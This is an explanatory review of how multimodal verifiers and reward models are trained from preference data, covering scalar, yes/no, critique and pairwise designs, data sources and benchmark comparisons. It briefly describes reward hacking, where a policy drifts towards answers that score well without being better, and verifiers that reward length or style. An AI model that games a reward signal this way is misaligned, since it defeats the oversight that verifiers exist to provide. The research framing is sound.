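# Training multimodal verifiers and critique models from preference data

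## What a multimodal verifier is and why it is hard to train

A multimodal verifier is a model that takes an image, a question about it and another model's answer, and estimates how good the answer is, often with a written explanation. Developers use verifiers to choose among several answers, to train other models, and to check outputs that are too numerous or too difficult for people to check.

*VL-GENRM* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the training of its verifier, VL-GenRM. The task is to describe a photograph of a zebra in a dry field. One answer describes the zebra's black and white stripes, the brown field with patches of green grass, and the scattered rocks. The other repeats it almost sentence for sentence but calls the animal a deer with "brown and white spots". The verifier generated a short comment on each answer. Its comment on the second begins, "The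 response incorrectly identifies the animal as a deer," and then cites the stripes as evidence that the animal is a zebra.

Both descriptions are fluent, detailed and equally confident, so a reader without the photograph could only guess which one is right. The comment on the accurate description confirms the zebra, the field and the rocks, but lists the missing mention of the tail as a fault. Since a good answer can receive a critical comment, the verifier still has to judge whether the fault matters. In VL-GenRM's format, the model then answers Yes or No to whether the response is of high quality overall.

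### The basic terms

The models that write such descriptions are vision-language models (VLMs), which are language models that take both images and text as input and answer in text. A verifier is any model that judges the answers of another model, which is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Most of the verifiers discussed here are also VLMs, with extra training in judging. A verifier is called a reward model if its output serves as a training signal, and a judge if it compares or grades answers in words. One model can be both.

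The zebra text and the deer text form a preference pair, meaning two answers to the same image and question, with the better one marked as chosen and the worse one as rejected. The rejected answer is also called the negative. A critique is a written comment on an answer.

The deer is a hallucination, a statement that the image contradicts or does not support. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) show another kind in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*. They asked LLaVA, an early open VLM, for the gender of the person riding a motorcycle in a photograph. LLaVA answered that the rider was a woman, though the motorcycle had no rider. Wrong colours, shapes and counts are common too. A verifier also has to catch errors unrelated to perception, since a VLM can read every label on a geometry diagram correctly and then get the algebra wrong.

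Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example inputs and target outputs, making each next token of the target (a word or piece of a word) more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses preference pairs to raise the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. It needs no separate reward model. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, the model produces several outputs for the same prompt, each output receives a score, and training makes the outputs that score above the group's average more probable. Best-of-N leaves the policy unchanged. The policy produces N answers, and the user gets the one that the verifier scores highest.

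Developers use SFT, DPO and GRPO to train both policies and verifiers, so it is easy to lose track of which model is being trained. When GRPO trains a judge, the outputs in the group are written judgements. In *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) give a judgement one point if its verdict matches the known preference and one point if it follows the required format.

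### What verifiers are for

The simplest use of a verifier is to select among answers. In best-of-N selection, a better verifier improves the answers from an unchanged policy, provided that at least one of the N answers is good. For example, in the text-only work *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) used a trained verifier to choose among solutions to grade-school math problems by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, which raised the share of problems solved from 73% to 93.4%.

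Verifiers can also help train policies. In reinforcement learning, the verifier's score can replace a human rating. The verifier can also rank several of the policy's own answers to produce new preference pairs for DPO. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Reward*, add that a good multimodal reward model can filter noisy examples out of training data. A verifier's mistakes do more damage in training than in selection, because training moves the policy towards whatever scores well, including answers that score well without being better, a problem called reward hacking. Sun and colleagues saw a version of this in their first experiments, where the reward model sometimes missed the policy's hallucinations. They also found that reinforcement learning made answers longer and that longer answers tended to contain more hallucinations, so they added a length penalty.

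The third use is oversight, meaning help for people who are responsible for more output than they can check. Li, Xie and colleagues (2023) used an AI rater in *Silkie* because they judged human rating infeasible at the scale they wanted. A harder problem, raised in *Generative Verifiers*, is that human-written explanations of what is wrong with an answer become costly and difficult to produce as models overtake people at reasoning. A critique could help with both problems by pointing a person to a specific detail, because checking whether an animal has stripes takes a second, while checking four paragraphs of description takes much longer.

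The argument that critiques help people oversee models is stronger than the evidence for it. In *LLaVA-Critic*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how closely their judge's scores and rankings agreed with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o and of human evaluators. Close agreement is a reason to let the judge replace a human rater, but it doesn't show whether a person who has the critique catches more errors. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) describes the general practice of replacing human raters with a stronger model as scalable but potentially biased, which seems true of verifiers used this way.

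### From human comparisons to trained judges

Learned rewards for VLMs date from 2023. In September, Sun and colleagues presented LLaVA-RLHF, by their account the first successful use of reinforcement learning from human feedback on a VLM. Crowdworkers compared 10,000 pairs of answers, with instructions to put honesty before helpfulness, and a reward model learned from these comparisons to give each answer a single score. By December, Li and colleagues had used GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading VLM, instead of crowdworkers to build VLFeedback, a dataset covering about 80,000 instructions. Four models drawn from a pool of 12 answered each instruction, and GPT-4V rated each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethical considerations.

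In August 2024, *Generative Verifiers* described a text verifier that reasons in writing before it answers Yes or No and uses the probability of "Yes" as its score. Xiong and colleagues followed in October with LLaVA-Critic, a VLM trained on 113,000 evaluation examples to grade or compare answers about images and explain its judgments. They describe it as the first open-source generalist evaluator of multimodal models; an earlier open model, Prometheus-Vision, scored answers against user-written criteria.

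In 2025, researchers began using reinforcement learning to train verifiers. R1-Reward and UnifiedReward-Think, the latter from Wang and colleagues, were trained to reason at length before choosing between two answers. VL-GenRM combined critiques, object-detector checks and repeated rounds of training on its own filtered critiques. In *MJ1*, Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026) trained a judge to describe the images first and then check each claim in an answer against that description. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026) at Meta AI trained one judge on several tasks together because judges trained on a single task generalised poorly. Training a reliable judge remains an open problem. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that 14 judges rejected wrong answers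 about 13 percentage points less often, on average, when the answers included a plausible explanation.

### Good data needs a good model

The VL-GenRM paper describes two difficulties in training a multimodal verifier. The first is a circular dependency. Manual labelling is expensive, so most developers have a larger VLM write or label the training answers, which means they need a strong VLM to produce the data for training one. The larger model's biases and blind spots may then pass into the data uncorrected.

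To check GPT-4V's ratings in VLFeedback, Li and colleagues had three people compare answers on 100 randomly sampled pairs. GPT-4V agreed with them 83.1% of the time on average. Li and colleagues considered this impressive, and it may be for subjective comparisons, but it still leaves about one label in six in dispute, and with such a small sample the true figure could be several points higher or lower. Some of the disagreements arose because GPT-4V had misread the image, which is the kind of mistake a verifier is supposed to catch. GPT-4V was also one of the 12 models being rated, and it gave its own answers an average of 4.70 out of 5, against 3.98 for the runner-up. It probably was the best model in the pool, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that using it as the rater may have biased the result towards its own tendencies, such as a preference for detailed answers.

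LLaVA-Critic depends on a stronger model in much the same way. GPT-4o wrote all the reasons in LLaVA-Critic's training set and scored the single answers. Only about 15,000 of the 113,000 examples are based on human preferences. One of the main tests measured agreement with GPT-4o, so it could not reveal errors that LLaVA-Critic shares with GPT-4o.

Verifiers are trained on a teacher model's judgments partly to save money, but human labels are affordable for modest datasets. Sun and colleagues paid $3,000 for their 10,000 human comparisons, or 30 cents each. Reinforcement learning further reduces dependence on the teacher when the correct verdicts come from another source. GPT-4o wrote the initial examples of reasoning for R1-Reward, but the reinforcement stage used the cases where GPT-4o had needed at least two attempts to reach the known verdict or had failed after three. The verifier could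 therefore learn from cases its teacher had failed to solve, though it was still limited by the quality of their labels.

Checking may also be easier than describing. Kumar and colleagues cite evidence that a VLM that hallucinates objects in a long caption will answer correctly when asked directly whether those objects are present. If that holds widely, a model could provide useful corrections to its own output without a stronger teacher.

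In VL-GenRM, Zhang and colleagues try to reduce the reliance on VLMs for training data by using object detectors to help establish what a photograph contains. This only partly removes the reliance, because a VLM with 72 billion parameters still wrote the initial critiques for a verifier with 7 billion.

### Errors of perception pass to the verifier

The second difficulty is with the rejected answers, which a verifier needs for contrast. The easy way to get them is to have a VLM answer questions and collect its mistakes, but that VLM's usual misperceptions then become part of the verifier's training data. The VL-GenRM paper calls this inherited modality bias (a modality is a kind of input, such as image or text) and calls the resulting harm negative example amplification. It compares the problem to a language textbook full of ungrammatical sentences, from which students pick up the errors.

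Rejected answers can harm a verifier in at least three ways, even though a textbook that clearly marked its bad sentences as bad might do no harm. First, the label may be false. A weak VLM sometimes gives a nearly correct answer, and a pipeline that labels all its output "rejected" trains the verifier to reject true statements. Second, the label may be true but too coarse. The deer description contains a dozen accurate remarks about grass, rocks and composition, and a single "No" for the whole text doesn't identify what is wrong with it. Critiques are meant to supply that information. Third, the verifier may be unable to detect the error because it has the same visual weaknesses as the policy. Sun and colleagues report something close to this. They started their reward model from the same fine-tuned VLM as the policy, and they blame that VLM's poor match between image and text for the reward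 model's failure to detect some hallucinations.

The way negatives are made can also teach the verifier to ignore the image. Kumar and colleagues point out that a judge can do better than chance without using the image if fluency, length or formatting correlates with quality in its training data. Pairing a strong model's polished answer with a weak model's clumsy one creates this kind of correlation. The zebra and deer example avoids it because the two texts differ only in the animal.

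Zhang and colleagues argue for amplification mostly by analogy. They also compare verifiers trained on different versions of their data and read one poor result as a sign of amplification, but the comparison does not separate amplification from other faults in that data. There is more direct evidence that a verifier can inherit the policy's blindness. As a remedy, Sun and colleagues gave their reward model extra facts about each image, including five human-written captions for many of the photographs, so that it could compare an answer with the captions as well as the pixels. This works only for images that somebody has already described.

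## Scores, yes/no answers and written judgements

A verifier can return a number, a single word such as "Yes", or a written judgement that ends in a verdict. The choice affects what a score means and how much computation each judgement takes. Written judgements might also be more accurate, because the model computes more before reaching a verdict, but published comparisons have produced conflicting results.

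### One number per answer

A scalar reward model is a VLM with a different last layer. As a VLM processes an image and text, it computes a hidden state, a list of a few thousand numbers, for each token and revises it layer by layer. The last layer normally converts a hidden state into probabilities for the next token. Developers replace it with a score head, which in the simplest case multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results. The reward model takes an image, a question and one answer as input and outputs one number, r.

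There is no correct value of r to train towards, since a preference pair only records which answer is better. The usual solution is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of comparisons. If the chosen answer scores r⁺ and the rejected answer scores r⁻, the probability that the chosen answer is better is

σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

and the training loss for the pair is

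−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻).

If the scores are 1.2 and 0.2, the margin is 1, the preference probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Equal scores would give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69, and swapping the two scores would raise the loss to 1.31. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly or only just ranks correctly affect training most, because the loss is already close to zero for pairs ranked correctly by a large margin.

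The loss depends only on the margin between the two scores. A model could add 100 to every score for one photograph, turning 1.2 and 0.2 into 101.2 and 100.2, and add nothing for another photograph, without changing the loss. So a score of 1.2 doesn't mean that an answer is good, and comparing the scores of a zebra description and a geometry solution isn't safe. Zang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found in *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* that their model's average scores differed between kinds of task. These differences do no harm in best-of-N selection or GRPO, which compare answers to the same prompt.

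Zang and colleagues also used low scores to find bad examples in existing training data. They report that low-scoring examples tended to contain hallucinations, empty answers or text that didn't match the image. This may work even though the loss doesn't guarantee it, because one set of weights scores every prompt, which limits how far the scores for different prompts can drift apart. In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to anchor the scores by penalising pairs whose scores didn't sum to zero. Accuracy generally fell as they increased the penalty.

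Margins can also be much larger than the evidence seems to justify. *Skywork-VL Reward* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports its model's scores for two solutions to a problem about the area of a circular sector, both of which reach the correct option, π/4. The more direct solution scored 5.86, and the one with repeated arithmetic checks scored −15.5. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that margin implies a chance of about one in two billion that the rambling solution is better. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to sensitivity to the quality of reasoning, but it could equally reflect a strong preference for a tidy style. The example doesn't show how the model would rank a concise wrong solution against a rambling correct one.

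A scalar model is attractive mainly because it uses little compute. It processes each input once and generates no text, so ranking eight answers takes eight passes through the network.

### Building a strong scalar model

Zang and colleagues' model, IXC-2.5-Reward, has 7 billion parameters and accepts text, images and video. Its score head uses the average of all the tokens' hidden states. Zang and colleagues froze the vision encoder, which processes pixels, and the small module that passes its output to the language model. They trained only the language model and the score head, on a mixture of public preference data and new pairs.

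They also dropped pairs in which the chosen answer was much longer than the rejected one, so that the model wouldn't learn to equate length with quality. But when they used the reward model to train a policy, leaving this filter out raised the policy's benchmark results. They attribute the rise to benchmarks whose AI judges give inflated scores to long answers.

The most common test for these models is VL-RewardBench, which has about 1,250 preference pairs in three categories: general questions, hallucination and reasoning. Random guessing would get 50%. Zang and colleagues' main result for IXC-2.5-Reward is 70.0%, against 62.5% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and 62.4% for GPT-4o. These figures are averages of the three category accuracies. When every pair counts equally, IXC-2.5-Reward gets 65.8%, the same as GPT-4o and slightly below Gemini's 67.2%. Its best category was general questions,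 which make up only 15% of the pairs, while hallucination makes up 60%.

Skywork-VL Reward starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open VLM from Alibaba, and its head uses the hidden state at the answer's last token instead of an average. Wang and colleagues trained it on about 190,000 pairs, first on multimodal pairs alone and then with text-only pairs added. They left out pairs whose answers were nearly equal in quality, since a model trained only with a ranking loss can learn little from them. The trained model scored 73.1% overall on VL-RewardBench, while the original VLM scored 48.0% as a judge. All of the improvement came from general questions and hallucination, and the reasoning score fell from 63.0% to 61.0%.

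For BaseReward, Zhang and colleagues varied one design choice at a time. With about 200,000 training pairs, a single-layer head scored 71.2% overall on VL-RewardBench. A head with two layers and a smooth nonlinear function (SiLU) between them scored 76.5%, and heads with three, four or five layers did worse. Small differences in these experiments probably mean little. Two layers with no nonlinear function between them can compute only what a single layer can, yet the two-layer version without one and the single-layer head differed by 0.5 points on VL-RewardBench and by 2.9 points on another benchmark.

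The finished BaseReward model, trained on 2.8 million pairs, got 82.2%. Combining its scores with those of a second model raised this to 84.4%. In a separate test, replacing the 7-billion-parameter base model with one of 32 billion raised accuracy only from 79.8% to 82.8%, a smaller gain than might be expected.

### A linear head on a frozen model

IXC-2.5-Reward and Skywork-VL Reward required retraining a language model with billions of parameters. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* that much of the information a verifier needs is already in a VLM's hidden states. They froze all of Qwen3-VL, a later model in the Qwen family, averaged the hidden states of the answer's tokens at one intermediate layer, and trained a linear head on the result. For the 2-billion-parameter model, the head has 2,048 weights. The training pairs were web captions and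 automatically altered copies of them, so nobody had to label preferences.

The choice of layer made a large difference. The best layer was 4 below the top in the 2B model (2 billion parameters), 6 below in the 4B model, and 12 below in the 8B and 32B models. In the 4B model, switching from the last layer to the best one added 5.8 points on the benchmark categories that Li and colleagues used to choose the layer, but only 2.1 points on VL-RewardBench. Earlier layers may work better because they retain more general information about the text and image, while the last layers specialise in predicting the next token. The method still needs some human labels to choose the layer.

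Other settings hardly mattered. With the VLM frozen and a fixed penalty on large weights, the loss has a single minimum, so the starting point shouldn't affect where training ends. The optimiser that Li and colleagues used doesn't strictly meet the conditions that guarantee this, but choosing among 540 combinations of settings changed the benchmark result by only 0.03 points.

Their loss also compares each chosen answer with rejected answers to other prompts. A batch of eight pairs gives 64 comparisons, 56 of them between different prompts. In principle, shifting all the scores for one prompt by the same amount now changes the loss.

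On VL-RewardBench, the 32B version scored 72.4% overall, 6.6 points above GPT-4o and close to Skywork-VL Reward. It scored 81.0% on hallucination, 66.3% on reasoning and 47.5% on general questions, where it did no better than guessing. Its average across the three categories is 64.9%, against 69.0% for Skywork-VL Reward. The head is therefore competitive mainly at detecting false descriptions, a task close to what its training pairs contained. Multimodal RewardBench is a broader benchmark that includes coding and safety. With 15,000 ordinary preference pairs, a frozen 2B model scored 57.7% on it, while retraining the language model on the same pairs gave 68.6%.

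Li and colleagues estimate that training the head takes about a thousandth of the compute of full fine-tuning, excluding the passes through the frozen VLM, which both methods need. Judging an answer still requires running the VLM once.

### Yes or no

A yes/no verifier keeps the VLM's original last layer. The prompt contains the image, the question, the answer and a fixed request to say whether the answer is correct. The score is the probability of one word:

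p("Yes" | image, question, answer)

Training is ordinary SFT, with "Yes" as the target for chosen answers and "No" for rejected ones. If the verifier gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8 for a chosen answer and "No" a probability of 0.7 for a rejected one, the losses are −log 0.8 = 0.22 and −log 0.7 = 0.36.

Because each answer has its own label, its score can be interpreted without comparing it to another answer's. If the verifier is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers that score 0.8 will be good. But the labels must then be correct in absolute terms, and in some preference pairs both answers are good and one is better. The Bradley-Terry loss handles such a pair correctly, but a yes/no verifier learns to answer "No" to a good answer.

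Yes/no verifiers are mathematically close to scalar models, although researchers call them generative. When "Yes" and "No" take up nearly all the probability, p("Yes") is approximately σ(a − b), where a and b are the logits for the two words. Both logits are weighted sums of the same hidden state, so their difference is too. A yes/no verifier therefore amounts to a linear score head whose initial weights come from what the VLM has already learned about the words "Yes" and "No", while a new score head has to learn its weights from scratch. Both types of model need one pass to judge each answer.

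DPO also produces a verifier without adding a head. The score of an answer is β × [log p(answer) under the trained model − log p(answer) under the starting model], where β is a constant. An answer scores highly if training has made it more probable. Substituting this score for r in the Bradley-Terry loss gives the DPO loss. Scoring an answer takes one pass through each model.

### A critique before the verdict

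A critique-first verifier such as VL-GenRM generates a critique of the answer and then a verdict. The score is p("Yes" | image, question, answer, critique). Training applies the usual next-token loss to both the critique and the verdict, so every training example needs a written critique as well as a label. Zhang and colleagues add a second, weighted loss term for the chosen answers and their critiques.

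The critique can help because the model generates the verdict with the critique as part of its input. Once the model has written that the animal has stripes, it can easily continue with "No" when judging an answer that calls the animal a deer. A false observation can lead to a wrong verdict in the same way. The score also depends on which critique the model happens to generate. Averaging over several critiques would make the score more stable, but would take several times as much computation. Even one critique takes much more computation than a scalar score, because a VLM generates text one token at a time, so a 100-token critique adds about 100 steps.

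A hybrid design, MM-RLHF-Reward, generates a critique and then applies a score head to it. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt this design for the BaseReward comparison, it averaged 62.8% across the VL-RewardBench categories, against 75.6% for a plain scalar model trained on the same pairs. They attribute the weaker result to the critiques, which GPT-4o wrote, and say that the original model did slightly better because people wrote its critiques. The original did score higher than the rebuilt version on Multimodal RewardBench (67.1% against 63.9%), but it averaged lower on VL-RewardBench (51.0% against 62.8%).

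### Judging answers against each other

A pairwise judge takes both answers and generates "1" or "2", with or without reasoning first. SFT or reinforcement learning can train it to give correct verdicts. Seeing both answers should make some judgements easier. The two zebra descriptions differ in only a few words, which a pairwise judge can compare directly, while a scalar model has to score each description separately and still get the two scores in the right order.

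Pairwise verdicts can be inconsistent, however. The judge may change its verdict when the answers swap places, or prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Scalar scores avoid both problems. Pairwise judging also requires many more judgements as the number of answers grows. To rank eight answers with R1-Reward, Zhang and colleagues compared every pair in both orders, which took 56 written judgements. Sixteen answers would take 240. When they used R1-Reward to train a policy, they spent a substantial part of the training time waiting for its judgements.

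A judge can instead rank all the answers in one prompt. This avoids repeated passes over the same image, but the input is longer and the order of the answers can still affect the ranking. A judge can also give each answer several scores, as GPT-4V did in VLFeedback. Separate scores make it easier to see why an answer did badly, but someone has to decide how to weight them before the verifier can select an answer.

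### Are written judgements more accurate?

The strongest case for written judgements comes from VL-GenRM. Zhang and colleagues compared five methods on one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with these accuracies on VL-RewardBench:

| Method | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar head, Bradley-Terry loss | 47.5 | 47.8 | 53.5 | 49.2 |
| VLM as a judge | 54.9 | 53.6 | 69.8 | 57.9 |
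| DPO | 53.6 | 70.1 | 46.9 | 61.8 |
| Yes/no | 63.9 | 68.9 | 54.4 | 64.5 |
| Critique, then yes/no, with iteration | 54.6 | 82.4 | 58.8 | 72.3 |

The critique-first verifier scores best overall because it is far ahead on hallucination, the largest category. The judge beats it by 11 points on reasoning, even though written working might seem most useful there. Zhang and colleagues attribute VL-GenRM's weakness on reasoning to its reliance on object detection, which helps little with abstract problems.

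It isn't clear whether the judge was fine-tuned. The paper describes the method as prompting a VLM without fine-tuning it, but also lists the judge's prompt among its training templates. Elsewhere in the paper, an untrained Qwen2-VL-7B scores 28.3% overall and 51.1% on reasoning. If that is the base model, prompting alone is unlikely to explain the judge's 57.9%. DPO may also have had worse data than the other methods, because the four figures in its row are identical to those given elsewhere in the paper for training on pairs without any checks by vision experts.

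The least informative figure is the Bradley-Terry model's 49.2%, about what guessing would give. A version of BaseReward built on Qwen2-VL-7B, apparently the same base model, got 78.5% with the same loss and far more data. But a small dataset is not enough to explain the failure. VL-GenRM's initial training data came from about 10,000 samples, and Li and colleagues reached 67.9% with 15,000 pairs and a linear head on a frozen 2B model, though their base model was newer. Something probably went wrong in this training run, so the 23-point lead over it is weak evidence about critiques. The lead over the yes/no verifier is more believable, at 7.8 points on the Qwen model and 3.5 on a second base model, InternVL-4B.

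The BaseReward comparison gives a different ranking. Zhang and colleagues trained each design on the same data and report these averages across the categories of two benchmarks:

| Design | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar head | 75.6 | 64.5 |
| Critique, then scalar head | 62.8 | 63.9 |
| Pairwise, verdict only | 73.1 | 69.3 |
| Pairwise with reasoning, before reinforcement learning | 64.1 | 72.5 |
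| Pairwise with reasoning, after reinforcement learning (R1-Reward) | 71.4 | 82.2 |

The scalar model is first on VL-RewardBench and nearly last on Multimodal RewardBench. Much of its deficit on the second benchmark comes from safety, where it scored 42.9% against R1-Reward's 99.6%, and coding, where it scored 49.3% against 79.6%. Zhang and colleagues expected more training data to close these gaps. With more data, the finished BaseReward scored 81.5% on safety but only 50.3% on coding. They attribute the low coding score to a lack of coding examples in the data.

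A scalar model can beat a model that writes out its judgements on reasoning and lose to it on perception. On VL-RewardBench, the scalar model scored 68.6% on reasoning pairs to R1-Reward's 63.8%, but 78.4% on hallucination to R1-Reward's 85.7%. Before reinforcement learning, the judge that reasoned first did worse on the same benchmark than the one that generated only a verdict, so written reasoning wasn't enough by itself.

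The scalar results on VL-RewardBench are probably somewhat inflated. Li and colleagues found that 326 of the benchmark's 1,247 pairs overlap with RLAIF-V, a preference dataset used to train IXC-2.5-Reward, Skywork-VL Reward and the final BaseReward. In their tests, models fine-tuned on RLAIF-V got 80% of the overlapping pairs right, compared with 60% to 64% for models not trained on it, but did no better on the rest. An effect of that size would add four or five points to overall accuracy. BaseReward would still be ahead of VL-GenRM if its 82.2% were five points lower.

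Li and colleagues also tested their 32B model as a judge that generates its verdicts. On a third benchmark, Multimodal RewardBench 2, the judge scored 64.6% and the linear head on the same model scored 59.9%. Generating a judgement can therefore extract information that a linear head misses, at least when the head's training pairs are mostly altered captions.

These results don't show that written judgements are more accurate in general. Models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss from base models of similar size have scored anywhere from 49% to 82% on the same benchmark, a wider gap than the one between output forms in either comparison. For finding false descriptions of images, a well-trained scalar model is about as good as a written judge and takes much less compute to run. For safety and coding, the best written judge is clearly better.

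A critique can also be useful when it doesn't improve accuracy, because a score alone doesn't show what the model is responding to. On the safety pairs of Multimodal RewardBench, Li and colleagues' 2B head got 99.8% and their 8B head got 18.7%. They traced the difference to length: the smaller model's head tended to score short answers higher, while the larger model's head favored long ones. An individual score would not have revealed this, and a written critique might not have either, since a model can write a sensible comment and still base its verdict on the answer's length.

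## Where preference pairs come from

A verifier learns whatever separates the chosen answers in its training data from the rejected ones, whether or not the difference has anything to do with quality. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, write the difference between two answers as a sum:

difference = preferred behaviour + shallow bias + noise

Preferred behaviour is what the verifier should learn, such as calling a zebra a zebra. Shallow bias is anything that tends to accompany the better answers without making them better, such as a phrase that the strongest model in the pool uses often. Noise is variation in wording that favours neither side. It slows learning because the verifier needs more pairs to pick out the preferred behaviour. Bias is worse because collecting more pairs of the same kind doesn't remove it.

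### Human ranking and correction

The most direct way to make a pair is to show a person two answers and ask which is better. For the 10,000 comparisons behind LLaVA-RLHF, Sun and colleagues sampled both answers from the same model at a moderate temperature of 0.7, so neither side had a consistent style of its own.

MM-RLHF is much larger; Li and colleagues count 120,000 human comparisons in it. A fixed set of models answered each prompt and people ranked the answers. In *DT2IT-MRM*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object that the stronger models in such a set win most of the comparisons, so a verifier can learn to recognise their style instead of judging the content. They trained a reward model on 50,000 MM-RLHF pairs. It scored 94.7% on the benchmark that accompanies MM-RLHF but 51.2% on VL-RewardBench, which is close to chance. Reliance on style could explain the gap, but a model trained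 on one project's prompts and annotations would probably do best on that project's benchmark anyway.

Long answers are also hard to rank. If one description misreads a clock and the other invents a bystander, annotators may disagree about which is better, and neither label gives the correct time. Yu and colleagues therefore asked people to correct answers rather than rank them. They had a VLM called Muffin answer 1,400 prompts, and annotators rewrote only the hallucinated segments. The corrected text became the chosen answer and the original became the rejected one. Answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions, 17% numbers and 10% attributes such as colour.

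Correction removes most of the bias and noise, since the two answers share all the text the annotator left unchanged. If an annotator misses a hallucination, it stays in both answers, so the pair is still valid but gives no training signal about that error. Yu and colleagues used the pairs to train a policy with a version of DPO that gives extra weight to the corrected segments. The share of the policy's image descriptions that mentioned an absent object fell from 50.5% to 12.2%, while LLaVA-RLHF, with seven times as many labels, scored 38.1%. The corrections don't explain all of this difference, because the two projects started from different models. Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned theirs on a human-labelled question-answering dataset and stopped cropping the training images, since cropping can remove objects that the text mentions.

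Estimates of the cost of human labels vary widely. In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) estimate that human annotation equivalent to their dataset, which starts from 100,000 prompts, would cost $500,000 to $1 million. They give no breakdown. At the 30 cents per comparison that Sun and colleagues paid, 100,000 comparisons would cost $30,000, so the estimate looks high for simple rankings. Lin and colleagues estimate that distilling the same data from GPT-4 would cost $5,000 to $10,000.

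### Ranking by a stronger model

VLFeedback is the best-known dataset of this type. GPT-4V rated four answers to each instruction, and any two answers with different ratings can form a pair. RLAIF-V replaces the proprietary rater with open VLMs and splits the evaluation of each answer into smaller judgements.

The typical error is a confident label based on the rater's own misreading. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model can't reliably rank other models' answers to a question it can't answer itself. They also note that the raters behind VLFeedback, LLaVA-Critic, IXC-2.5-Reward and Skywork-VL Reward had no reference answer. Their criticism of RLAIF-V is instead that its open raters aren't capable enough.

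One response is to use several raters. In *VERITAS*, Xu, Zeng and Chen (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Doubao 1.5 Pro each score about 96,000 single answers from 0 to 5. They rescaled each rater's scores within each kind of task, so that a generous rater wouldn't dominate, and then took a weighted average. A rater got more weight if its scores varied a lot between answers but stayed close to the average of the three raters. Policies trained on the resulting data did better on all six benchmarks than policies trained with a plain average, though some differences were tiny. On MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, the weighted average led to a score of 59.1 and the plain average to 57.6.

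Averaging across the three raters can cancel a mistake that only one makes, but not one that they all share. A rater that is often the only one to notice real errors also gets less weight because it disagrees with the others.

### A weaker model's answers as negatives

A developer can avoid rating answers by pairing good answers from people or a strong model with a weaker model's answers to the same prompts, which are treated as the rejected ones. This saves money, but the preferred and rejected answers then come from different sources as well as differing in quality. According to Zhang and colleagues, part of IXC-2.5-Reward's data has this problem because a single model generated the rejected answers.

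In an extreme case, Li and colleagues trained a linear head on a frozen 2-billion-parameter VLM, using human captions as the chosen answers and a VLM's captions of the same images as the rejected ones. The head scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below the 50% expected from guessing. It had learned to tell human writing from model output, which lowered its accuracy on a benchmark where models generated both answers. In four further tests, the head chose among 16 captions of each photograph and did worse than random choice every time. Between 41% and 43% of its choices mentioned an object that wasn't in the photograph, compared with 37% to 41% of random choices.

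Pairs of this kind also tend to be too easy. Zhang and colleagues define preference strength as how much better the chosen answer is than the rejected one, and they say that most pairs in IXC-2.5-Reward's data are strong. They argue that a model trained mainly on strong pairs needs more data and tends to overfit, because it rarely has to distinguish a good answer from a slightly better one.

For questions with a known answer, the developer can sample one model many times and pair a correct response with an incorrect one. MMPR, a large public dataset, relies heavily on this method. It avoids pairing responses from different models, but a response can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning and still be labeled as the preferred one.

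### Injected errors

Another way to get negatives without a rater is to damage good answers. POVID, a public dataset of this type, consists of answers with deliberately inserted errors. The version with the inserted error is known to be worse, so nobody has to compare the two.

Lin and colleagues use this method for captions and other open-ended answers. The VLM, Llama 3.2 with 11 billion parameters, first generates two answers to each question. One becomes the chosen answer. The VLM then alters the other, with instructions to replace one or two specific details while keeping the length, structure and style. Different versions of the prompt ask for the change near the beginning, middle or end, so that its position doesn't reveal it. Because the two texts begin as separate answers, they usually differ in wording too, as answers do in real use. The drawback is that the chosen answer may contain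 hallucinations that the altered one doesn't.

The model doesn't always follow these instructions. In the city skyline example Lin and colleagues use to illustrate the method, the chosen answer describes a busy downtown of 40- to 50-storey skyscrapers whose glass reflects the afternoon sun. The altered answer describes a quiet suburb of 10- to 15-storey colonial buildings whose brick facades "absorb the evening moonlight". It makes far more than two changes, and a reader could guess which description is false without seeing the photograph. A verifier trained on many pairs like this could learn to detect odd prose instead of checking the image.

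Li and colleagues avoid that risk by making the edits with simple rules instead of a model. They start from web captions and replace words for colour, number, size or position. Other rules reorder and drop sentences, or attach the end of another image's caption. About half of the pairs differ in a single word. A program can make 22,000 pairs in 10 seconds on one processor core. But the edits cover only a few kinds of error, and rules that swap words can't produce a faulty step in a geometry proof.

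Zhang and colleagues argue that verifiers trained on injected errors generalise poorly because they learn to recognise edited text. Li and colleagues' results partly answer this argument. Their heads preferred an original caption to a copy with one false edit at least 93% of the time. But when the edit kept the caption true, the 2B head chose the original only 51% of the time, so it was responding to something about the facts and not just to signs of editing. The 8B head chose the original only 29% of the time on these true edits, which is harder to explain.

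### Agreement among samples

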